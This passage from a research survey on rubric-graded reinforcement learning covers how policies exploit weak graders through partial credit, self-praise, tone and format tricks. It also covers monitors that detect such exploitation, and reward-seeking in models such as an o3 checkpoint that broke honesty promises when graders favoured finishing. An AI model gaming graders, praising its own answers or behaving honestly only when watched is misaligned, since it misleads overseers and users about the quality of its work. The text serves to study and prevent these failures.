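The Scale AI team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. They trained on each set twice, changing only the grader, which was weak (GPT-4o-mini) in one run and strong (GPT-OSS-120B) in the other. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its marks had no effect on training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The strong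 grader agreed on 92 per cent of both.

To see what training was teaching the policy, they looked only at criteria that it had just begun to pass. For each criterion $k$ of prompt $i$, with weight $w_{i,k}$, let $N_{i,k} = 1$ if the training grader passes the current answer but failed the one from 25 steps earlier. Let $J_{i,k} = 1$ if all three panel models say that the current answer fails. The *exploitation rate* is

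$$\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}\, J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}}.$$

Suppose the policy gains credit on twenty equally weighted criteria between two checkpoints, and the panel unanimously rejects eight of them. The rate is then 40 per cent. A ninth criterion that only two panel members reject wouldn't count, so the measure is cautious.

| Subject | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
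| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, the whole panel rejected about two-thirds of the policy's new credits. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were no safer, as their rejection rates also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

Part of the rise could come from how the rate is defined. Once a policy stops making real progress, many of its newly credited criteria are ones that flip between pass and fail by chance, and a lenient grader's mistakes may make up a larger share of those. The HealthBench scores are therefore important supporting evidence, because they use physicians' rubrics and a different grader. The policy trained with the weak grader rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450 while its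 training reward kept rising. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 31.9 at step 350 and was still at 31.6 at step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues found three kinds of wrong credit, including the two common ones mentioned in the previous section. The last column of the table below adapts each to the vitamin C question.

| Error | Share | A case from the study | Vitamin C illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
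| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The answer listed several examples, but the criterion wanted at least three explained | The criterion wants the upper limit and the risks of exceeding it, and the answer gives only the limit |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The answer made a recommendation without the required reason for it | The criterion wants a denial that vitamin C cures colds, and the answer says only "rest and drink plenty" |
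| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The grader accepted a related concept in place of the one required | The criterion wants the modest effect on a cold's length, and the answer says that vitamin C "supports immunity" |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Stricter instructions may not help much, because the grading prompt already required both graders to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. Writing single, exact criteria, as the previous section recommends, gives the grader fewer chances to make these mistakes.

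The panel makes mistakes too. Against about 3,200 expert marks in each subject, its members scored 79 to 81 on a measure of agreement that counts passes and fails equally. The weak grader scored about 75, but the strong grader scored 80, as good as the panel. It is hard to say which is right when the strong grader and the panel disagree, and some of the 15 to 21 per cent in medicine may be the panel's mistakes. Such mistakes are a much less plausible explanation for the rise under the weak grader.

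### When the rubric leaves something out

The same team then compared the medical policy trained with the strong grader against the untrained model. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they judged without it. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
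|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' design may explain this. About nine-tenths of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6 per cent for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Answers nearly tripled in length. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, yet the judges rated the trained model's answers slightly less safe.

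Much of the drop in factual correctness seems to come from padding rather than a higher rate of error. The judges had instructions to base that rating on the *number* of false claims, with 5 for one or two and 1 for five or more, and to rank a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. A longer answer could therefore get a lower rating even if the same proportion of its claims were false. When the policy met more inclusion criteria on a given prompt, its answer tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false didn't change (−0.01). Readers still have more false claims to deal with.

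Nobody has tested whether the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline. That would require retraining the policy with more weight on avoiding errors, which Mahmoud and colleagues suggest but did not do. They also did each training run only once, and all the judges were language models, which might share a bias against long answers.

A stronger grader also helped here. As measured by GPT-5.4, the overall rating fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But even in the best run, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model on only 37.6 per cent of prompts.

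### Grader biases towards length, format, tone and self-praise

Graders may also reward features that no criterion mentions. The best known is length, but recent measurements of this bias conflict. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models as judges of paired answers and found a length bias below 0.011 in all of them, far smaller than in studies from 2023. *Judging the Judges* (2026), using a different test, found that three of its five judges clearly preferred padded answers, while Claude preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Developers can't assume the size or direction of the bias, so they should test their own grader by padding some answers without adding information and checking how its judgments change.

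Self-praise can be far more damaging. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained a policy on science rubrics after it had learned to imitate answers from a larger model that could see the rubrics. By step 600, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2 per cent of the policy's answers for referring to the rubric or praising themselves. One answer, which was supposed to derive a formula in statistical physics, received full marks. It stated that it was "at least 7000 words long" and that it "meets the rubric criteria".

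They regraded the flagged answers with the same grader but told it to give no credit for such claims. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Another policy, which had learned from the larger model's word-by-word predictions instead of finished answers, had only 1.7 per cent of its answers flagged, and its score barely fell. For the final evaluation, they made the grader quote the text that satisfied each content criterion, then checked that the quotations appeared in the answer. This safeguard takes little extra effort, and developers could also use it during training.

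The reward affects how often a policy ends its answers with a summary or self-assessment. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) counted 10 such answers in 541 from the untrained model, 15 to 23 from policies trained with the paper's own reward, and 133 from a policy trained with a rival reward.

### When a policy discovers a bias

Real graders have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting biases themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

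$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $R_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary rubric score and $b$ is 1 if a second grader finds the planted feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a three-part format, a kindly closing phrase, and self-praise. They tried each one on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy.

They dated the start of exploitation to the step at which two signals had both passed set thresholds: the average gap between $R$ and $R_{\text{clean}}$, and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the feature.

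| Planted bias | Tasks | Exploitation began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | HealthBench | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Format | VerInstruct | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | Step 478 | 0.53 |
| Tone | VerInstruct | Never | – |
| Format | HealthBench | Never | – |

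The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. If $P_g$ and $P_p$ are the shares of good and poor answers that contain it, the ratio is

$$\frac{P_g/(1-P_g)}{P_p/(1-P_p)}.$$

An odds ratio of 0.53 means that if 10 per cent of poor answers contain self-praise, only about 5.6 per cent of good ones do. Training towards good answers therefore makes self-praise rarer, and self-praise increases only if the bonus for it outweighs this effect. A kindly closing phrase is about as common in good answers as in poor ones, so the same training doesn't make it rarer. If a feature is more common in good answers, ordinary training makes it more common still, even before the bonus has much effect.

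That explanation is plausible, but it rests on only six runs, and the order isn't perfect, since particular words on VerInstruct had the highest ratio but came third. A feature's rarity probably matters too. The team suspect that the policy never found the last two biases because it hardly ever produced the features on those tasks.

A bias discovered late can still do harm. The self-praising policy scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. Self-praise did more damage there than any other planted bias. Such damage can go undetected on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 scored by the policy trained without a bias.

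*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicts which flaw a policy will exploit first by multiplying how often the starting policy produces a pattern by how often the grader wrongly accepts it. For example, if each training step has 256 answers, a phrase that appears in 2 per cent of them and fools the grader 60 per cent of the time earns about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. A phrase that appears in 0.5 per cent and fools it 90 per cent of the time earns only 1.2, so the policy should exploit the less convincing phrase first.

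In the main experiment, the policy exploited the grader in 12 of 36 runs, and the pattern with the highest product appeared first in all 12. The grader's error rate alone predicted the first pattern in only six. However, the product predicted only which pattern would appear first. In several runs, another pattern that fooled the grader more reliably took hold later.

All the exploitation happened on hard prompts. On these prompts, a trick that the grader rewards is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. Developers should check the hardest prompts separately.

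These graders compared mathematics answers with a reference, and the tricks were crude, such as writing "Thought process:" and nothing else. The policy used these tricks so rarely that Lyu and colleagues had to teach it them first. The method may not work as well for subtle biases such as tone.

### Finding the start from training logs

A real training run has no clean score to compare with. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that has to detect exploitation from the prompts, answers, rubrics and training scores alone. It compares early and late answers, looks for a suspicious feature, counts how often that feature appears at various training steps, and narrows the search to where the count starts to rise.

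The agent detected exploitation in all six runs where it occurred. Its estimates of when exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because its estimate for the format bias was 82 steps late. That bias emerged so gradually that the estimate still fell within the range of reasonable starting points. A general coding agent with the same underlying model was off by 33 steps on average. Simpler monitors, which read three answers at each of 16 fixed steps and judged each step separately, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs, and giving them the training scores didn't help. The specialised agent cost about five cents per run.

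It identified when the problem began more accurately than what the problem was. In one run it correctly flagged the closing phrase "feel free" but labelled the problem as excessive length. The test included only runs with exploitation, so it could not measure the false-alarm rate.

Comparing only the first and last checkpoints doesn't show when exploitation began. An early version of the agent, which used a different model, made only this comparison on a run where exploitation began around step 116. It put the start at step 631, the final checkpoint.

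### What slows exploitation down

**Stronger graders** have the clearest supporting evidence, but they cost more and can still be fooled. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that graders that don't reason before judging are easy to exploit. Policies trained with reasoning graders scored well even with a stronger judge. However, they did so by writing answers that also deceived other language-model judges, so a high score from a second model doesn't prove that an answer is good.

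**The self-internalization gap** can indicate when to stop without any outside grader. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then measured how likely the policy was to write those same answers with and without the rubric in view. If $\ell_{\text{with}}$ and $\ell_{\text{without}}$ are the average log-probabilities per token, the gap is

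$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\big].$$

The gap is normally negative. For example, if the averages are −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. This is a useful target because even the untrained medical model received a score of 0.75 from the panel when it could see the rubric, but only 0.25 when it couldn't.

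Within each of the four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. The gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the training reward peaked at or near the end of every run. In medical runs with the weak grader and three policy sizes, stopping when the gap peaked would have lost at most 0.13 per cent in panel reward. Stopping at the highest training reward would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 per cent, so using the gap would have helped slightly.

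The measure can't detect gaps in the rubric, because a policy that has fully learned a bad rubric would score very well on it. In the medical run with the strong grader, the measure kept improving to the end, although judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

**Rubric Dropout** makes the rubric a moving target. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step. With $m_k = 1$ for each criterion they keep and 0 for each one they drop, the reward is

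$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}.$$

All the answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. Any one criterion will often be missing, which is meant to stop the policy from relying on a trick that satisfies it.

Qwen3 models were trained on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers to other questions. In the medical run without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72 per cent. The table shows the scores Claude gave models of this size.

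| Run | Medicine: peak | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping 60 per cent in medicine gave 27.7 per cent, worse than no dropout. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group did worse still, at 27.0 per cent, perhaps because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

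The science result is encouraging, but the medical gains could be due to chance. The largest was 3.0 points, for a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 26.2 per cent with dropout and 23.2 per cent without it. A second run with the same type and rate of dropout scored 23.1 per cent.

Dropout also mattered less than stopping training in time. In science, the ordinary run peaked about ten points above the best dropout run's later average. Dropout is mainly useful for limiting the harm if training runs too long.

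Repeated criteria weaken the method, because if three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, all three disappear only one time in eight. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the later scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain again came from the 4-billion-parameter medical model. With the earlier run of each method, dropping criteria separately did better.

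For truthfulness, some criteria should probably never be dropped. If each step removes two of the five vitamin C criteria at random, one step in ten, on average, will remove both criteria about the supposed cure, and an answer that endorses the myth will not be penalized for it. The team mentioned exempting certain criteria as a possible extension but did not test it.

### A monitoring routine

Before training, developers can test the grader on about fifty answers and several edited copies of each: one with padding, one with headings, one with a warm closing and one with a sentence of self-praise. If the grader scores the copies higher than the originals, it needs to be fixed or replaced. Developers can also count how often the starting policy already writes these things, since the common ones are the most likely to spread during training.

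The next step is to set aside a few hundred prompts and choose a held-out grader that never contributes to the reward. It should be stronger than the training grader and come from a different model family than both that grader and the policy. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that Gemma judges tended to overrate other Gemma models on HealthBench, in one case by nearly 11 points, though Llama judges showed no strong bias of this kind. The held-out grader should also be checked against human marks, preferably on difficult criteria. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grader errors, reports that 18 judges were between 56 and 85 per cent accurate on hard, disputed criteria, where guessing would get 50.

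Every 20 to 25 steps, have the policy answer the reserved prompts and log the following:

| What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Scores from the training grader and the held-out grader on the same answers | The training score rises while the other stalls or falls |
| Exploitation rate, with the held-out grader in place of the panel | It climbs over several checkpoints |
| Wanted and unwanted criteria, separately | Only the wanted ones improve |
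| Answer length and number of false claims | Both rise |
| Stock phrases, headings and self-praise in the top-scoring answers | One of them spreads quickly |
| Comparison with the starting model, judged without the rubric | The judge prefers the starting model |

One extra round of grading per checkpoint by the held-out grader provides most of this data. The comparison without the rubric takes more work and could run at every second or third checkpoint. It shouldn't be left until the end of training, because it is the only check in the table that measures an answer's overall quality independently of the rubric.

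A simple stopping rule is to end training when the held-out score has gone two checkpoints without a new high, then return to the best checkpoint. With the HealthBench scores from the Scale AI experiment, which are 50 steps apart, this rule would have stopped the weak-grader run at step 300 and kept the model from step 200, and stopped the strong-grader run at step 450 and kept the model from step 350. Noisier scores need a longer wait because two low scores in a row can happen by chance.

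Training should also stop if the judge without the rubric comes to prefer the starting model, even if the held-out score is still rising. That pattern suggests the rubric is missing something, so the remedy is to add penalties for whatever got worse, for example through the attacks and repairs of *Rubric Armor*. If the held-out grader uses the same rubric but rejects the credit newly given by the training grader, the training grader needs replacing or the criteria need to be more exact. In either case, it is safer to resume from a checkpoint saved before the problem began, because the latest one has already learned the exploit.

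People should also read some of the answers, since a policy can learn to deceive several models at once. They should see high-scoring answers from early, middle and late in training, in random order and without the scores. In a check of this kind on the CHERRL runs, five of the researchers rated how strongly a planted feature showed in 120 answers. Any two of them gave the same rating 85 per cent of the time. But they had a definition of the feature, whereas someone monitoring a real run would first have to notice it.

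## Judging whether the trained model is more truthful

Monitoring helps developers decide when to stop training, but they also need to evaluate the finished model. To claim that a reward made a model more truthful, a developer should be able to show that users now get fewer false statements, that this didn't come from refusing to answer or leaving out useful facts, and that the reward caused the improvement. The evidence also has to come from a measure that training didn't optimise. Human approval seems a natural choice, because most training rewards only approximate it.

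### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared human approval of a model's answers with the answers' correctness, before and after training. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. In the other task, a similar-sized model wrote programs. They rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests, to imitate how people check code in practice.

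Thirty-five people hired on the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether the answers and programs came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
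| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of these runs. With the task-specific reward, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The trained model's made-up evidence was more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors, because evaluators used the full three minutes on both models' answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

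Later work weakened this result considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, read the code and found that training had cut passages of about 5,000 tokens to under 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could no longer be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given the passage. For most questions, neither the policy nor the reward model had the information needed to identify the right answer, so training could mainly teach the policy to be persuasive.

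With the full passages restored, a newer base model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. Chandna and colleagues reran only the Chatbot Arena version and didn't repeat the human study. They attribute the whole effect to the missing text, but their own control only partly supports this. When they cut the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The older base model or the lack of step-by-step reasoning may therefore have contributed. The programming task had a milder version of the fault, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

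The 24-point rise in false approvals is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does, but it is still good evidence against using quick human approval as the final test. These evaluators had three minutes for a 5,000-token passage, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read.

### Five factuality methods on one benchmark

Automatic factuality scores don't depend on readers' patience, but they have other problems. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five published methods for making models more factual, and none of the original results reproduced in full. FLAME and FactAlign train on stored answers that a factuality score has ranked or labelled. KnowRL and FAITH are built around short answers and reward suitable refusals. FactGRPO is Amatya and colleagues' name for a reward by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues that favours precision, detail and relevance.

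| Method | Published result | Rebuilt result |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 5.6 points more factual on biographies than standard preference training, and as helpful | 2.6 points more factual, but preferred in only 37.7% of helpfulness comparisons |
| FactAlign | Factuality score up 24.8 points | Down 2.6 when retrained without part of the data; the released model beat its base by 2.7 |
| KnowRL | Accuracy on attempted questions up from 1.9% to 4.6% | Up from 2.0% to 5.7% with the released model |
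| FactGRPO | Biography precision up from 25.9% to 47.1% | Up from 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH, without its retrieval stage | Precision up 1.2 points | Up 0.3 points |

FLAME's gain looks even smaller when compared with the same kind of model before any preference training. That model scored 53.9 on biographies, and the rebuilt model scored 54.2. Standard preference training had lowered the score to 51.6, so most of FLAME's gain came from avoiding that drop.

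The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B with each method and tested all the versions on the same questions, with the same judge and claim checker.

| Model | Biography precision | Precision, relevant claims only | Supported claims per biography | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.1% | 28.3% | 12.0 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 10.6 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 11.7 | 43.5% |
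| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 11.3 | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 30.1% | 10.1 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.4 | 17.0% |

No method was significantly better than the original model overall. FAITH had the highest precision because it produces very little text. Its supervised fine-tuning stage trains the model to imitate the short reference answers in question-answering datasets, and this cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. FactGRPO had one significant gain, of 0.017 on a score that combines precision and coverage of relevant claims, but the gain was no longer significant when the team slightly raised the number of claims needed for full coverage.

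FactGRPO's reward can give high scores to irrelevant claims. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained without the relevance term wrote that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The answer's precision term was 0.93. The relevance term is worth at most 0.1, so restoring it would have made little difference to the ranking of such an answer.

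True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36 per cent of the final FactGRPO model's biographies. The other methods that wrote long answers had similar or higher shares, up to about 46 per cent. The original model averaged 1.4 such claims per biography, compared with 1.1 for FactGRPO. The reward gives credit for these claims, but this short training run hadn't taught the model to write more of them in biographies.

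For every model that answered at length, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on more general questions. A second judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels, though FactGRPO's and FAITH's large losses remained. FLAME's own reward scored the original model's answers higher than those of the FLAME-trained model.

These results cast more doubt on the evaluations than on the methods. The common benchmark used a single 8-billion-parameter model, small trainable adapters instead of full training, and one run per method. FactGRPO was trained for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number. FAITH lacked its retrieval stage, and several other components were substitutes for ones the original teams hadn't released. Longer training could produce larger gains or more filler.

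### How a headline score hides a loss

The scores for two of the models show why a single number isn't enough. Both were tested on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. KnowRL was given 500 questions, and its headline score is its accuracy on the ones it attempted. FactGRPO was given 1,000, and its score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on attempted questions and accuracy on all questions.

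| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Headline score | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowRL's starting model | 9 | 440 | 51 | 2.0% | −431 |
| KnowRL, as released | 2 | 33 | 465 | 5.7% | −31 |
| FactGRPO's starting model | 34 | 154 | 812 | 5.7% | −120 |
| FactGRPO | 52 | 534 | 414 | 6.6% | −482 |

Both headline scores rose. KnowRL's nearly tripled even though the model got fewer questions right, because the score excludes questions the model declined. KnowRL gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for an error, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds two-thirds. On questions this hard, refusing is sensible. The model gave 407 fewer wrong answers and only 7 fewer right ones, which is better for almost any user, but the higher "accuracy" doesn't mean the model knows more.

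FactGRPO's final model gave 18 more right answers than the original model but also 380 more wrong ones, which is a loss unless a wrong answer does less than a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good. The model already gave 54 right and 530 wrong answers after imitating example answers and before any reinforcement learning, so the reward didn't cause the increase in wrong answers. Someone who compared only the original and final models would wrongly blame reinforcement learning.

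### Truth or the grader's taste

A model can also do well because it has learned to work out what graders want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because an honest model and a model that aims to please an honest grader give the same answers. They separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader:

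1. Generate thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and another on a set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they show the behaviour.

If $R_g$ is the rate when the grader prefers the behaviour and $R_o$ the rate when the other authority does, the measure is

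$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_g}{1-R_g} - \log\frac{R_o}{1-R_o}.$$

A positive value means the model sides with its grader. To test the method, the team trained models to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time.

They then tested checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. One task forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and finishing its work. An earlier checkpoint broke the promise 40 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. The gap in log-odds grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

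The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time even before it was given any documents. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, so its honesty seems to have depended on the reward. The experiments cover only coding environments, and hidden differences between the sets of documents might favour one authority. The experiments also don't show that a model trained on the rewards in this report would behave the same way.

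The method would adapt easily to factual questions. One copy of the model could be taught that graders prefer confident answers and users prefer hedged ones, and another copy could be taught the reverse. If only the second copy gives hedged answers such as "probably 1984", the model has learned to follow graders' preferences rather than to report doubt.

A simpler check is to vary whether the prompt mentions grading. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which researchers trained a version of Claude on badly flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. The trained model behaved no worse than the ordinary model on safety tests unrelated to hacking or grading. When the researchers added a visible grader and told the trained model it would be graded, it did things it otherwise refused to do.

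Training can also spread features that the grader doesn't reward, if they tend to occur in answers that it does. The average amount of a feature $f$ in a policy's answers changes over a small update by roughly

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f] \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, r),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\eta$ the size of the update. This is part of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, and for agreement it gives the same result as the weak-pressure formula based on the reward tilt. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested it on a very simple policy trained with GRPO. A trait that was absent from the reward became more common when it went along with rewarded quality and less common when it went against it. If no answer had the trait to begin with, nothing changed.

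Suppose 60 per cent of a policy's answers are true, and the reward is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. The phrase "the evidence shows" appears in 40 per cent of the true answers and 20 per cent of the false ones, or 32 per cent overall. The reward does not depend on the phrase, but ideal training at a pressure of 1 raises the overall figure to 36 per cent because more of the answers are now true. The phrase still appears in 20 per cent of the false answers.

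If the phrase spreads among false answers too, the grader may be rewarding it. A developer can check by deleting the phrase and scoring the answers again. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) defines a feature's *price* as the average drop in score when someone removes the feature without changing any other character. In the example, the price is zero. A positive price for a phrase that adds no information suggests that the grader rewards the phrase itself.

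Researchers are trying to use such calculations to analyse real training runs. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They tested it on several training pipelines. They aim to remove the causes of bad traits instead of correcting each trait after it appears.

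Training diversity might be one such cause. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Højmark's team suggest this is because tracking what the grader rewards works in many environments, while most other habits work in only a few. Combining rewards for correctness, citations and rubric scores would cover more qualities, but if this hypothesis is correct, it could also give the policy more practice at pleasing graders.

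### What laboratories measure

Laboratories now test honesty and sycophancy with many benchmarks. OpenAI researchers added a small share of conversations to ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and humility about knowledge. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks covering deception, honesty, sycophancy, reward hacking and health. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on reward hacking and deception.

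That breadth is encouraging because a trick that fools one grader shouldn't help on dozens of different tests. But a count of improved benchmarks doesn't show how large the gains were, or how many came from answering less. A model that recognises tests could also improve on all of them.

According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's system cards, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

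Outside testers also measure cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security company Gray Swan found cheating rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with several rivals in double figures. A low rate is good news, but a model that never cheats can still give wrong answers confidently.

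### An acceptance test

The following test combines these lessons with those from the earlier stages. Developers should write down the pass marks before they see any results.

| Part | What to ask | What to record | Reason to reject the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' opinions | The same question with no opinion, a right one and a wrong one, each opinion with and without a checkable reason | Accuracy in each version | It resists wrong users but also ignores right ones with good reasons |
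| Knowing when to answer | Answerable questions and similar ones that have no answer or lack the necessary evidence | Right, wrong and declined, as counts | It declines many questions that it used to get right |
| Long answers | Biographies, explanations and advice | Relevant true claims, false claims and missing key facts | Precision rises only because useful facts disappear |
| Sources | Questions with documents, some of them altered | Support for the most important claims, and whether answers respond to the altered text | It cites passages that don't support the claims, or that had no effect on the answer |
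| Signs of grading | The same prompts with and without any mention of a grader | The difference in errors and refusals | It is more truthful only when it expects a grade |

For short questions, the developer should choose the penalty $L$ for a wrong answer in advance and compare models by the number of right answers minus $L$ times the number of wrong ones. The developer should still report coverage and error rate beside that score.

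The trained model needs at least three comparisons: with the original model, with the version from just before reinforcement learning, and with a version trained for equally long on the old reward. The last comparison separates the effect of the new reward from that of more training. Repeating the main run with a different random seed would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

Asking each version the same questions also makes small changes easier to judge. When Amatya's team added reinforcement learning to FactGRPO's imitation stage, 38 of the 817 TruthfulQA answers changed from wrong to right and 42 from right to wrong, a net loss of 4 questions, or 0.5 percentage points. The standard error of that change is about $\sqrt{38+42}/817$, or 1.1 points, so a true gain or loss of one point could easily have gone unnoticed. Halving the error would take about four times as many questions.

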